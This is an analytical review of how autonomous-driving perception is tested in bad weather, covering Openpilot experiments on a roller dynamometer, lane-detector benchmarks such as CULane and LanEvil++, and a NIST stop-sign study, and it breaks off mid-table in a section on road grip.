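| Decision | A path and a target speed | Traffic disturbance | Another car cutting in |
| Operation | Commands that make the car follow the path | Vehicle-dynamics disturbance | A crosswind or a slippery road |

"Rain" is therefore too vague for a test plan, because engineers have to treat its effect on the sensors and its effect on tyre grip as different disturbances. The manufacturers define a vehicle-dynamics disturbance as one in which perception and decision work normally but the car can't adequately control its motion. In a perception-only perturbation, the vehicle dynamics stay normal while the image gets worse.

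The perception class also includes causes other than weather. A heavy load can tilt the car and its camera, and a bicycle rack can block a sensor.

Weather and traffic can combine in endless ways, so engineers use physical mechanisms to keep the number of tests manageable. The framework has tables that match possible causes with the mechanisms by which they disturb each sensor. When several causes share a mechanism, engineers can choose one to represent the rest. The range for that cause must be at least as severe as the conditions in the system's operational design domain, meaning the conditions its makers designed it for.

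Engineers judging a perception disturbance first distinguish missed detections, where the system fails to detect something real, from false detections, where it detects something that isn't there. They then decide how severe the conditions should be. The aim, taken from a United Nations safety principle, is to prevent injuries that are both reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

Some limits on the test conditions come from law. For example, if the authorities close a road when visibility falls below 50 metres, the tests don't need fog any thicker than the fog that produces that visibility. Converting this limit into a simulator setting takes care, because the matching fog density depends on the contrast threshold used to define visibility. Other limits come from records of rainfall, brightness and the height of the sun.

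Engineers then add the disturbance to a traffic situation, such as another car cutting in. Within the foreseeable range, the system must avoid collisions at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, defined as someone who has the necessary skill, obeys the law and stays attentive.

The verdict applies to the whole system, including the software that combines the sensors and everything after it. If the camera loses a vehicle in fog but the radar still tracks it and the car brakes in time, the system passes. Beck and colleagues, by contrast, tested Openpilot with the radar switched off. Their method is better for finding a weakness in the camera software, while the manufacturers' method is better for deciding whether a car with several sensors is safe. The manufacturers separate the causes when they choose tests, but the framework also provides for tests with combined disturbances.

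ISO 34502, *Road vehicles* (2022), an international standard for automated driving on limited-access highways, makes a similar division. It has separate annexes for critical scenarios related to traffic, perception and vehicle control. A critical scenario has at least one factor that makes harm more likely or more severe. The annexes offer guidance rather than requirements.

The standard and the manufacturers' framework both come from Japan, so their agreement isn't independent support for the division. METI, Japan's industry ministry, says in its announcement *New International Standard Issued for the Scenario-Based Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022) that Japan proposed the standard and drew on the ministry's own SAKURA project. METI calls the three groups "recognize," "judge" and "operate".

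ISO explicitly allows testers to apply its process to a component or subsystem as well as to the whole vehicle. One of its sample targets applies only to perception and sets the number of hours in which the perception system may pass at most one wrongly perceived object to the control software.

But the standard's method for finding critical scenarios considers only general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view. It leaves out the weaknesses of a particular product, such as a machine-learning algorithm that detects an object but misclassifies it, and ISO refers engineers to other methods for those. An engineer can use the standard to decide to include fog and low sun in the test plan, but still has to run a particular network on the images to find out whether it misjudges the car in front.

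## An experiment with Openpilot and a real car on rollers

Beck and colleagues tested whether a cheap replay of camera images could predict how a real car would behave in the same simulated weather. Tests with a real car take time and money, but a software model may respond quite differently from the real car. They therefore ran the same tests with a real Toyota on rollers, with CARLA's own vehicle physics, and as a replay along a fixed path.

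### The car and its two tasks

The car was a 2019 RAV4 on a steerable dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the front wheels turn left and right while they spin. The RAV4's wheel speeds controlled the virtual car's motion, so during any delay in the RAV4's brakes, the virtual car kept moving towards the vehicle ahead, as a real car would on a road.

When a car brakes hard on a road, its nose dips and its camera tilts downwards. The rollers can't reproduce this tilt, and the bicycle model that moved the virtual car can't represent it because it calculates only position and heading.

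In the first task, Openpilot was set to drive at 30 mph towards a stationary vehicle 125 metres ahead. At a constant 30 mph, a car covers that distance in 9.3 seconds. Braking at 3 m/s², it needs about 30 metres to stop, so Openpilot had about 95 metres to recognise the vehicle and decide to brake. An attentive human driver would find this easy in most weather.

In the second task, Openpilot followed a vehicle that was driving at 30 mph. A distance error usually does less harm here. If the controller tries to keep a gap of 24 metres and the software overestimates every distance by 20 per cent, the car settles 20 metres behind the other vehicle. The time gap shrinks from about 1.8 seconds to 1.5, but the car can follow at that distance indefinitely.

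The weather and light conditions were a clear sunset, noon, night, rain with fog, and sun glare. The vehicle ahead was either a black sedan or an ambulance. Beck and colleagues made five runs with the real car for each stopping condition, 45 in all, and three for each following condition.

### Measuring a near miss

The main measure of danger was the smallest time to collision in a run. Time to collision is

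TTC = d / (v − v(lead))

where *d* is the distance to the vehicle ahead, *v* the speed of the test car and *v*(lead) the speed of the other vehicle. At 30 mph and 40 metres from a stationary car, it is 3 seconds. The formula applies only while the gap is closing.

The paper prints this fraction upside down, as speed divided by distance. That value would have units of 1/seconds, rise as danger grows, and drop to zero whenever the car stops, so the minimum over a run would be zero for every successful stop. The results make sense only with distance divided by speed, so the mistake is almost certainly a misprint, not a calculation error.

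If a car brakes steadily at *a* and stops with a gap *g* to spare, its smallest time to collision is √(2g/a), provided *g* isn't very large. The table uses this formula to show how a distance error should affect this time for the invented car described earlier, which brakes from 30 mph at 3 m/s² once it estimates the gap at 50 metres.

| Detection ratio | True distance when braking starts | Outcome | Smallest time to collision |
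|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50 m | Stops 20 m short | 3.7 s |
| 1.25 | 40 m | Stops 10 m short | 2.6 s |
| 1.50 | 33 m | Stops 3 m short | 1.5 s |
| 1.60 | 31 m | Stops 1 m short | 0.9 s |
| 1.70 | 29 m | Hits the vehicle at about 4 mph | 0 |
| 2.00 | 25 m | Hits the vehicle at about 12 mph | 0 |

Time to collision falls faster and faster as the car approaches the point where it can no longer stop. After that it stays at zero, because the time to collision is zero at the moment of contact in any crash, however severe. The measure is therefore good at ranking near misses but can't rank crashes by severity.

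Time to collision is also a poor measure of safety when one car follows another at a nearly steady speed. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 1 mph has a time to collision of about 45 seconds, which looks very safe, but its driver would have only a second and a half to react if the vehicle in front stopped instantly.

Replay avoids a problem with measuring steering in a closed loop, where the measure (the predicted position's distance from the middle of the lane) combines the car's current position with the software's plan. If the car is 40 centimetres to the left of the middle and the software correctly plans a gentle return, the predicted position half a second later will still be well to the left.

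### The real car crashed and the simulated one rarely came close

Many of the stopping runs with the real car ended in a collision or near-collision, while the software-only runs with the same driving software and weather showed little danger. One likely reason is that a real car responds to its controls with a delay, which uses up stopping room that a distance error has already reduced. A team that tested Openpilot only with CARLA's vehicle physics could have concluded that it handled all these conditions well.

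This comparison also limits what can be concluded about weather from the crashes. A stationary vehicle is a hard case for Openpilot even on a fine day. comma.ai lists stationary vehicles in the same lane among the software's *Limitations* and warns that it can brake only up to a limited strength. Radar was also disabled, so some of the danger was there before anyone changed the weather, and the useful evidence is in the differences between conditions.

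Surprisingly, the safest stops came in sun glare, where a human driver would expect the most trouble. Glare could have made the network underestimate the distance to the vehicle and brake early, so the safer stops don't show that it detected the vehicle more clearly. The result also depends on how CARLA renders glare, and a real low sun could affect the network differently.

### How closely distance errors matched the danger

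Over the 45 stopping runs, the detection ratio and the smallest time to collision had a correlation of −0.89, on a scale from −1 to 1. The more Openpilot overestimated the distance, the closer the run generally came to a crash. The square of the correlation is 0.79, so a straight line through the data accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in the smallest time to collision.

The 45 runs covered only nine conditions, and the five runs in the same weather behind the same vehicle resemble one another, so the result is less certain than it would be with 45 independent runs. The 95 per cent confidence interval would then be −0.81 to −0.94, whereas with nine independent results it would be −0.55 to −0.98. The relation would still be clearly negative across that wider interval, but it could be a good deal weaker than the reported figure.

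Part of the correlation could also arise because the same error in metres produces a higher ratio at short range. Suppose the software always places the vehicle 5 metres too far away. The ratio is 1.13 at a true distance of 40 metres and 2 at 5 metres. A car that gets closer for any reason, such as slow brakes, will then have higher ratios towards the end of its run, even though its perception is no worse. The short distance would be partly a cause of the high ratio, not just a result of it.

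Replay avoids this problem because its path is fixed, so the second main result is more convincing. Beck and colleagues compared the detection ratio in replay with the real car's average time to collision across the nine conditions and found a correlation of −0.90. The conditions' order of danger was nearly the same in replay as on the rollers.

This correlation is also uncertain because it rests on nine points, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.59 to −0.98. Putting conditions in order is also easier than predicting a particular outcome. Even with a correlation of −0.90, the spread of the real averages around the predicted line is about 44 per cent of their original spread. That is good enough for choosing which conditions to try on the rollers, but it's a weak basis for saying that a car will stop with 2 metres to spare in one kind of weather and crash in another.

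The study's tables also include a correlation of −0.87 from eight data points, with a p-value of 0.02. The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this strong by chance if there were no relation. The usual formula gives about 0.005 for eight points and 0.02 for six, so either the number of points or the p-value is probably wrong. Both p-values are below the usual 5 per cent threshold, so the correlation is statistically significant either way.

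Even a perfect correlation would not show how the weather caused the late braking. Fog might increase the distance estimate or delay the network's recognition of a vehicle, and it may well do both. A tester could separate the two effects by running the car in clear weather and adding 20 per cent to the distance that reaches the controller. If the car then stopped as late as it did in the bad weather, the distance error would be enough to explain the late braking.

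### Fog in small steps and the sun all around the car

If replay predicts the real car's behaviour, researchers can use it to test conditions they don't have time to drive in. Beck and colleagues used it for 95 runs with different amounts of fog and 333 with different positions of the sun.

Fog had little effect up to a setting of about 40 per cent in CARLA. Beyond that the results grew steadily worse, and the authors estimated that the car would crash above 60 per cent. This estimate relies on the relation between perception errors and danger found in the nine conditions in which the car was driven. None of these had thick fog, and the closest was the rain condition, which included a small amount.

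The 40 per cent threshold is also hard to interpret, because CARLA's fog setting has no physical unit. The flat part of the curve may mean that Openpilot copes well with light fog, or that the lower settings put very little fog between the camera and the vehicle. Plotting the same results against measured contrast would show which is true. The curve's general shape, flat at first and then steadily declining, still shows engineers where a few more tests would be worthwhile.

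In the sun sweep, the worst results came with the sun behind the car and to its right. Beck and colleagues attribute them to the shadows of pillars. With the sun there, shadows fall forwards and to the left, into the camera's view. Glare can't be the explanation, because the camera faces away from the sun. Shadows also cause problems for Openpilot in other circumstances, and comma.ai lists them in *Limitations* among the things that can interfere with lane centring.

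The explanation is plausible, and a tester could check it by removing the pillars' shadows from the rendered scene without moving the sun. If the errors disappeared, the shadows would be the cause, and the finding would depend on where the pillars stood relative to the camera. A scene without the pillars might have a different worst angle or none, so the finding would not show that Openpilot has a general weakness when the sun is at the right rear.

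Openpilot's timing varies slightly from run to run, so the worst of the sweep's 333 results will look bad partly by chance. Comparing that result with those from neighbouring sun positions helps show whether shadows caused it. A real effect of shadows should fade gradually as the sun moves a few degrees, while a chance result would stand alone among good ones.

Together, the sweeps are the strongest practical argument for replay. The team drove only one condition with the sun in front, sun glare, and it gave the safest stops. Someone who tested only that position might have concluded that sunlight was harmless, and few testers would have thought to try the angle that caused the most trouble.

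### Where the evidence is thin

The conditions don't separate the effect of the weather from the effect of the vehicle ahead. Five kinds of weather and light with two vehicles would make ten combinations, but the team drove nine conditions, so at least one combination is missing. An ambulance is taller and wider than a sedan, and a network may use apparent size to judge distance. A black sedan also stands out less at night. When two conditions differ in both weather and vehicle, the data don't show which difference changed the estimate. This weakens any ranking of weather types but has little effect on the claim that replay predicts the real car, since both were tested with the same vehicle.

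The replay paths all came from night runs behind the black sedan, so in every other condition the replayed images only approximated what the real car's camera captured. This mismatch probably made agreement harder to achieve, which counts in the method's favour. Replaying several paths would show how much the correlation depends on the choice of path.

The study also did not reduce the wheels' grip in rain. This matters less for a gentle stop, because braking at 3 m/s² needs a friction coefficient of about 0.31, and ordinary wet asphalt normally offers more than that. But a car that detects the danger late and has to brake hard may need all the available grip, so a real wet road would matter most in the runs with the largest perception errors.

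The sample is small even for a test with a real vehicle. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), which covers laser scanners as well as cameras, reports 298 runs of the driving model alone, 298 with hardware in the loop and 119 with a vehicle. It also reports drives in a real car with mud or raindrops on the windscreen, in sun glare, on wet roads and under heavy cloud, with only three runs for each condition.

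### Newer versions of Openpilot

Beck and colleagues tested one version of Openpilot, and comma.ai has since replaced much of what they measured. The company's 2025 release note *openpilot 0.10* reports a significant improvement in detecting stopped vehicles, especially when the car approaches them slowly. Comma.ai had been discarding 78 per cent of the low-speed images from the training data for this task. It cut that share to 52 per cent, so the network saw many more examples of queues and stopped cars. If the network that Beck and colleagues tested had learned from similarly few examples, that may help explain why it struggled with a stationary vehicle.

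comma.ai checked the change in 25 CARLA scenarios in which the car approached a stopped vehicle at various speeds. This is close to the stopping task in Tennessee, but the release note describes no variation in the weather. The check also looked at the probability that the network assigned to a vehicle being there, which is a different output from the distance. A network can be 99 per cent sure of a vehicle and still place it 10 metres too far away.

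The same release removed the model predictive controller from steering, and from speed control in comma.ai's Experimental mode, where the network itself controls acceleration and braking. The standard Chill mode still used a conventional rule based on the vehicle ahead, so overestimating the distance to that vehicle could delay braking much as it did in the RAV4.

In *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai trained the driving policy, the network that chooses the car's actions, entirely on video from a learned simulator. The simulator is a large neural network that predicts what the camera will see next. A separate network still detects lane lines and the vehicle ahead, but Openpilot now uses these outputs mostly for the driver's display, keeping the estimate of the vehicle ahead as a fallback.

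The detection ratio would mean something different if the experiment were repeated with the newer end-to-end mode. In the older version, the controller used the distance estimate, so an error in it could make the car brake late. In the newer mode, the software could display a wrong distance and still brake correctly, or display the right distance and fail to brake. A replay test would therefore have to record the policy's braking output and compare it between clear and foggy images along the same path.

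The gap between the real car and the simulated one might change as well. During training, comma.ai now adds random delays and errors to the steering, throttle and brakes, so the policy learns to drive a car that doesn't respond immediately. If slow responses caused many of the near misses on the rollers, this training could prevent some of them, but confirming that would require new runs with a real car.

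A later weather test, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), runs Openpilot in a closed loop in CARLA, in scenes with misleading effects on the road such as shadows and reflections, and evaluates its driving decisions. It focuses on lanes and uses a simulated vehicle, so it doesn't repeat the stopping runs on the rollers. comma.ai still warns drivers in *Limitations* that heavy rain, snow, fog and direct sunlight may stop both lane centring and cruise control from working as intended, but gives no threshold for any of them.

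## The case for testing perception without driving

Beck and colleagues needed a car, a set of rollers and 45 stopping runs to compare nine conditions. A tester who only wants to know how well software reads images can leave out the driving, give the software thousands of images with known right answers, and count its mistakes.

Testing with many cases can reveal small differences between detectors. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of the vehicles in fog. With 45 independent cases, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way, so a tester could hardly tell this detector from one that finds 85 per cent. With 5,000 cases, the margin is less than 1 point.

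The cases have to be independent, though, and neighbouring video frames are almost identical. CULane, a public collection of 133,235 road images often used to compare lane detectors, comes from about 55 hours of video. *GFSR* (2026), which presents a new lane detector, removes more than a third of CULane's roughly 88,900 training images as near-duplicates, leaving 55,698.

Labels showing where the lane lines are let the tester recognise an error that was there before the weather changed. The labels aren't perfect, because people draw them. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) noticed in *HG-Lane* that the detector ADNet found a lane line on the far left that CULane's annotators had not marked. Under the scoring rules, a real line that nobody labelled counts as a false detection.

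Stored images also allow a fair comparison between detectors, because every detector tested on CULane gets the same images, even one invented years after the recording. The tests have no controller that could mask a detector's mistakes. They don't measure whether a better score leads to better driving.

### What the scores count

LanEvil++, the set of misleading road scenes in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, uses two common scores for lane detection. Accuracy is the share of points along the real lines that the detector places within 20 pixels of their true position. The F1 score counts whole lines, and a detected line is correct only if more than 85 per cent of its points are. F1 combines two quantities:

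precision = correct lines / all lines reported

recall = correct lines / all real lines

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose there are 100 real lines and the detector reports 90, of which 72 are correct. Precision is 80 per cent, recall is 72 per cent and F1 is about 76 per cent.

The 85 per cent rule can make F1 collapse when accuracy falls only slightly. If a detector places 90 per cent of the points correctly on every line, its accuracy is 90 per cent and its F1 is 100. If rain reduces that share to 84 per cent on every line, accuracy falls by 6 points and F1 falls to zero.

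A tolerance in pixels also allows larger errors at greater distances. LanEvil++ images are 1,280 pixels wide and cover 90 degrees, so with a 20-pixel tolerance, a line can be about 31 centimetres out of place at a distance of 10 metres, or 1.25 metres at 40 metres, and still count as correct.

CULane has its own matching rule. It treats the real line and the detected line as strips 30 pixels wide, and divides the area they share by the total area they cover. The usual threshold for a match is 0.5. For two parallel strips *s* pixels apart, the ratio is (30 − s)/(30 + s), so the detected line can be up to 10 pixels off. A stricter threshold of 0.75 allows only about 4 pixels.

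For vehicles, pedestrians and signs, the usual score is average precision. The detector gives each object it reports a confidence value. The tester goes through the reports from most to least confident and, each time one correctly identifies another real object, notes the precision, which is the share of reports so far that are correct. Suppose there are four vehicles, and the ranked reports are right, right, wrong and right. Precision is 100 per cent at the first two vehicles found and 75 per cent at the third. The fourth vehicle counts as zero because the detector never finds it. The average is about 69 per cent, although benchmarks differ in the details of the calculation.

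Relative performance under corruption is the score on corrupted images divided by the score on clean ones. A detector that scores 40 on clean images and 24 on corrupted ones keeps 60 per cent of its performance. This ratio can make a weak detector look better than it is. One that falls from 30 to 21 keeps 70 per cent, but it is still worse than the first in bad weather.

Ranking detectors by the share of their score they keep in misleading scenes can give different results depending on the score used. In LanEvil++, a detector called SCNN keeps 94 per cent of its accuracy in these scenes and another called GANet keeps 91 per cent, but SCNN keeps 77 per cent of its F1 score and GANet keeps 82 per cent. GANet is clearly the better detector, since its accuracy in the misleading scenes (80.6 per cent) is higher than SCNN's in the ordinary ones (69.4 per cent).

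### From photographs to streets

Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which set the pattern for corruption benchmarks. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to photographs that a network has to classify.

In the same year, Michaelis and colleagues applied the method to object detection, including street scenes, in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*. Standard detectors kept only about 30 to 60 per cent of their performance. Dong and colleagues extended it to 3D detection, which also locates each object in space, in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions* (2023). They tested detectors that use laser scanners as well as cameras, and found that camera-only detectors were especially vulnerable to degraded images.

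These benchmarks made it easy to test a new network, because anyone could run the same code on the same pictures. But most of their disturbances affect the whole image regardless of what it shows. Two alternatives from lane detection research are real images sorted by condition and artificial scenes with patterns that resemble lane lines.

### Lane detectors in darkness, glare and shadow

CULane's 34,680 test images come from city driving and fall into nine categories, which *SAMIRO* (2025) lists as normal, crowded, night, no line, shadow, arrow, dazzle light, curve and crossroad. Night, shadow and dazzle light concern lighting, but no category covers rain, fog or snow.

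The F1 scores below, in per cent, come from the comparison in *GFSR*.

| Detector | Normal | Dazzle | Shadow | Night | No line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 90.6 | 58.5 | 66.9 | 66.1 | 43.4 |
| LaneATT | 91.7 | 69.5 | 76.3 | 70.8 | 50.5 |
| CondLaneNet | 93.5 | 70.9 | 80.9 | 74.8 | 54.1 |
| DLNet | 94.1 | 76.2 | 84.0 | 76.2 | 56.8 |

SCNN dates from 2018, and DLNet is one of the strongest detectors in the comparison. DLNet scored less than 4 points higher than SCNN on normal images, but almost 18 points higher on dazzle, 17 on shadow and 10 on night. Testing only on normal images would have missed most of this progress.

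Progress at night has been slow recently. A small version of CLRNet, a 2022 detector, scores 75.1 per cent, and *DiffusionLane* (2025) reports 76.8. The gain is less than 2 points in three years, and some of it may come from a larger network.

The 18-point gap between DLNet's normal and night scores reflects differences in streets and traffic as well as darkness, because CULane's night images are separate recordings rather than darkened copies of the daytime images. The lowest scores in the table come from roads with no visible painted lines, which is unrelated to lighting.

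The stricter matching rule lowers DLNet's overall score from 81.2 to 64.8 per cent, so many of the lines it finds are several pixels out of place. *GFSR* suggests this is because detectors choose among candidate lines by their confidence that a line exists, which may not reflect how accurately they have placed it, particularly in low light. The new detector therefore estimates placement quality separately and uses both values to choose.

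Zhao and colleagues filled the gap in weather data with a generative model that redraws ordinary CULane images as snow, rain, fog, night or dusk and keeps their lane labels. They trained CLRNet only on ordinary images and tested it on 1,000 images for each condition. CLRNet scored 87.3 per cent in normal conditions, 71.5 in rain, 58.3 in fog and 51.8 in snow.

CLRNet improved greatly when the training images included the artificial weather, scoring at least 84.9 per cent in every condition. But the same generator produced the snow in both the training and test images, so the network may have learned how that generator renders snow.

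### Shadows and reflections that resemble lane lines

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built road scenes in CARLA for *LanEvil* and added things that might hide a lane line or that a detector might mistake for one. The extended version, LanEvil++, has the same 94 scenes and 90,292 images but tests more kinds of software. The training set has 40,000 ordinary images, and the test set has 50,292 images. Each test scene has an ordinary version and one or more misleading versions of the same road.

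LanEvil++ uses 14 kinds of misleading scene, each at five strengths. The team chose them partly from American and British crash records, which list shadows, dazzling reflections and blocked views among the causes of accidents. The table shows the average losses across seven lane detectors, in percentage points, calculated from the paper's results.

| Category | What it contains | Light or weather? | Accuracy lost | F1 lost |
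|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | Cracks, repairs, tyre marks, guard rails | No | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Traffic | Pedestrians, vehicles, bicycles | No | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Shadow | Shadows of street lights, fences, rails, wires | Yes | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Reflection | Reflected sunlight and street light, shiny vehicles | Yes | 6.9 | 13.4 |

Across all the misleading scenes, the detectors lost an average of 5.27 points of accuracy and 10.49 points of F1. They did clearly worse in the two categories that depend on light or weather than in the other two. Shadows reduced accuracy the most, by 7.20 points, but reflections reduced F1 slightly more. The paper's abstract gives 7.20 points as the maximum loss from shadows, but that figure is an average, and GANet lost 9.6 points.

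Zhang and colleagues found the same order of accuracy losses in 1,400 real images, where one detector lost 13.6 points in shadow and 7.5 on damaged roads.

LanEvil++ also tests two effects at once, using 100 images for each pair. Road damage and traffic together lowered GANet's accuracy by 8.6 points, about the sum of their separate effects. Shadow and reflection together lowered it by 9.2 points, less than either did alone in the main test. This mismatch with the main test probably comes from the choice of images, so 100 images per pair are too few to determine how these effects combine.

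The benchmark also tests vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words. Four such models for driving answered questions about short clips, such as questions about the lanes or what the car should do. Another language model graded how closely each answer matched the expected answer in meaning. On average, the grade fell by 2.03 points out of 100. Traffic caused the largest drop (3.51 points in the paper's text, though its table gives an average of 3.3), and shadow caused the smallest, 0.56 points.

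This doesn't show that vision-language models handle shadows better, because the questions test position less strictly. A model can describe a street correctly without locating its lane lines to within 20 pixels. Dolphins, the model with the smallest loss, also had by far the lowest grades in ordinary scenes.

The team then tested two systems driving in CARLA. They chose eight misleading scenes, ran each five times, and started the car 5 to 10 metres before the misleading part of each scene. A run counted as a failure if the car moved more than 28.5 centimetres sideways within 2.5 seconds. LMDrive, a driving system based on a vision-language model, failed 77.5 per cent of the time in misleading scenes and 11.25 per cent of the time in ordinary ones. It crashed at the roadside in one scene with shadows from a railing.

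Openpilot drove into a wall in a scene with tyre marks. It deviated by more than the limit in 92 per cent of frames with road damage, even though road damage was the mildest category in the image tests. In the earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, Baidu's driving software, Apollo, stopped in six of eight misleading scenes.

Small robots also drove on a model road with shadows from an overhead lamp or patches that imitated road damage. A robot that steered with LaneATT completed 32 of 40 runs without the shadows or patches and 9 of 40 with them. For a robot controlled by vision-language models, the number of completed runs fell from 23 to 4.

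The proposed defence for lane detectors starts with training images on which the detector does badly and finds the areas that influenced its output most and least. Where these areas don't match the real lines, it cuts them out and pastes them into other training images. The detector then trains on more of the patterns that confuse it, with correct labels. This raised the accuracy of two detectors by an average of 4.23 points, compared with less than 1.5 for other methods. For vision-language models, the defence also adds a short text before each question, tuned to direct the model's attention to the road. Together with the image method, this raised the models' grades by 3.82 points.

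### Why a shadow can do more harm than a loss of contrast

Suppose the road has a brightness of 80 and a worn lane line has 120, on a scale of 0 to 255. A uniform haze that halves all contrast reduces the difference between them from 40 to 20, but the line is still the strongest long, narrow feature on the road. Software can often recover the line by stretching the contrast, unless the haze is so thick that the difference is lost in the camera's noise.

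When low sun shines through a railing, the shaded road might have a brightness of 30 and a strip of sunlight between two bars a brightness of 80. That difference of 50 is greater than the real line's, and the strip is also long, narrow and bright. Stretching the contrast strengthens both the line and the strip.

A strip of sunlight can mislead a simple lane finder. *Weather Effects on Obstacle Detection for Autonomous Car* (Song, Wetherall and colleagues, 2020) describes software that converts the camera image to a view from above, looks for strong changes in brightness and colour, and fits a curve to the points it finds. The strip produces such points along its whole length, so the fitted curve may follow it. Noise usually produces scattered points that don't form a line.

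Many neural networks are also designed around assumptions about shape. CLRNet, for instance, starts from a set of possible lines and collects evidence from the image along each one. A shadow that runs along the lane can support a false line at every point, while a dark patch of the same area affects only a few points. The shadow also stays in the same place on the road between frames, so combining frames won't filter it out like noise.

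When contrast is low, the detector may report no line, and the car can then warn the driver, but a shadow may lead the detector to report the wrong line with high confidence.

The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. LanEvil++ doesn't compare a lane-shaped shadow with a loss of contrast that changes the image by the same amount. In CULane, DLNet scores higher in shadow than at night or in dazzle, probably because shadows of trees and buildings seldom look like lane lines. A tester could check the explanation by turning the same shadow to fall across the road instead of along it. If the detector then recovered, the shadow's shape and direction would be the cause.

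### A stop sign in fog, rain and darkness

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology varied weather and obstruction together. They sent a virtual car towards a stop sign in CARLA at a constant 30 mph. The car never reacted to the sign, so the detectors received images of it from the same distances in every scene.

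Five detectors, all trained on the same everyday photographs, gave a probability that the sign was there. The team set any value below 0.20 to zero and averaged the five. The average had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance, and then stay there. The formula for that distance, in metres, is

stopping distance = s · r / 3.6 + s² / (250 · f)

where *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction coefficient. The team set the limit at 25.55 metres, for a dry road. With a friction coefficient of 0.25, their formula gives 50.7 metres, but they kept the dry-road limit in rain too. This makes the scenes easy to compare, but a pass in rain doesn't mean that the car could have stopped.

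The first set had 972 scenes, covering every combination of three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four degrees of obstruction. The second set had 1,056 scenes with more extreme weather and more obstacles, as well as signs with altered colours and textures.

Fog density and the sun's height were the most influential weather settings. Thicker fog made detection worse at every level of obstruction, and results were least stable in dense fog and darkness. But this ranking depends partly on the range chosen for each setting. The sun went from high in the sky to 10 degrees below the horizon, which covers the full change from day to night, and CARLA's percentages for fog and rain don't share a scale.

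Many scenes caused no trouble. Vassilev and colleagues picked out several that did, including these:

| Scene | Average probability at 25.55 m | Distance at which it reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance partly hiding the sign, clear day | About 0 | Just under 13.6 m |
| Same ambulance, heavy rain at night | About 0 | About 12.6 m |
| Same ambulance, heavy rain by day | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Same ambulance, cloud, rain and fog at night | About 0 | 11–12 m |
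| Altered sign, dense fog and low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

At 30 mph, a car travels 13.4 metres in one second. With a one-second reaction time, it would pass the sign in most of these scenes before it began to brake. But the ambulance caused most of the delay. Adding rain, fog and darkness shortened the recognition distance by only a metre or two.

The same was true of the altered sign. The average probability at the stopping distance was about 0.40 both in bright, clear weather and with the sun ahead of the car and 10 degrees below the horizon. The paper describes the second scene as glare, but a sun below the horizon is closer to dusk.

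An average over five detectors measures how hard a scene is, but it can't show whether a particular car would stop. If three detectors give 0.95 and two miss the sign, the average is 0.57 and the scene fails, though a car with any of the three would have recognised the sign. The spread between detectors isn't a dependable warning either, because sometimes all five missed the sign and so agreed closely.

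The team also made two runs with a real car, in which a person partly hid the sign. At 25 mph, none of the detectors recognised the sign before the car came within its stopping distance of 19 metres. At 10 mph, the average probability was high until the car was about 10 metres away, then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 before recovering. These runs support the finding about obstruction, but they didn't test bad weather.

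### What an average can hide

Critics of image tests can object that an average over many kinds of disturbance hides the failures that matter. For example, when Zhao and colleagues trained CLRNet on six times as many ordinary images, its overall score rose only from 68.7 to 68.9 per cent. Its score rose 4 points in normal conditions and 6 in snow, but fell 7 at night and 4 at dusk.

The average can also understate an improvement in particular conditions. *PoseDriver* (2026) tests lane detection on OpenLane, another collection of road images. Its medium-sized model scores 63.6 per cent overall, only 0.2 points more than a larger competitor, but it leads by 3.2 points in extreme weather and 3.7 at night.

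The strength of an effect matters as much as its type. In LanEvil++, the weakest effects lowered accuracy by 2.51 points and the strongest by 19.07, with an average of 5.27. If all five strengths had equal weight in that average, the middle three would have to lower accuracy by only 1.6 points on average, less than the weakest, so the strongest must have had much less than equal weight. A reader who saw only the average would greatly underestimate how much the strongest shadows and reflections can lower accuracy.

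Researchers can solve these problems without new tests by changing how they report results. Each image has its own result, so they can publish a score for each condition and strength, and weight any average to suit the question. Suppose a detector scores 95 in clear air and 40 in fog, and 2 per cent of driving takes place in fog. The weighted average is 93.9, which is a fair estimate of the detector's performance over a year but a poor basis for deciding whether to use it in fog.

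CULane's score treats each image separately, so it can't show failures that last for several frames. The stop-sign study tracked the average probability over a sequence. In rain at night, with the ambulance in the way, it rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres and fell to 0.55 three metres later. A braking system that relied on this probability might start to brake and then release the brakes. Testers with video can report the most consecutive misses as well as the total.

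The size of an error is harder to recover. Under CULane's rule, a line 11 pixels out of place is as wrong as one 100 pixels out. Either counts as both a false line and a missed one, so the detector would have scored better by reporting no line. A car that followed the first line might stay in its lane, while one that followed the second could leave the road. Measuring the error in metres, with its direction, would distinguish the two cases. A simulator can supply the true positions needed for this, but CULane's labels give only positions in the image.

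## The case for testing weather together with road grip

In their stop-sign study, Vassilev and colleagues used the stopping distance for a dry road even when it rained. People who want to test weather and grip together object to this. Rain shortens the distance at which a car detects a hazard and lengthens the distance it needs to stop. A car may therefore pass one test with a rainy image and another on a slippery road, and still crash on a real wet road.

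The usual formula for the distance a car needs is

stopping distance = v · t + v² / (2μg)

where *v* is the speed in metres per second, *t* the delay before the brakes take effect, μ the friction coefficient and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The first term is the distance covered during the delay. The second is the braking distance if the car uses all the available grip. At 60 km/h with a delay of 0.5 seconds, a car needs about 27 metres at a friction coefficient of 0.75 and about 56 metres at 0.3.

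Suppose, for illustration, that the car detects a stationary vehicle from 80 metres away in clear air and from 40 metres in rain.

| | Dry grip: needs 27 m | Wet grip: needs 56 m |
|---|---|---|
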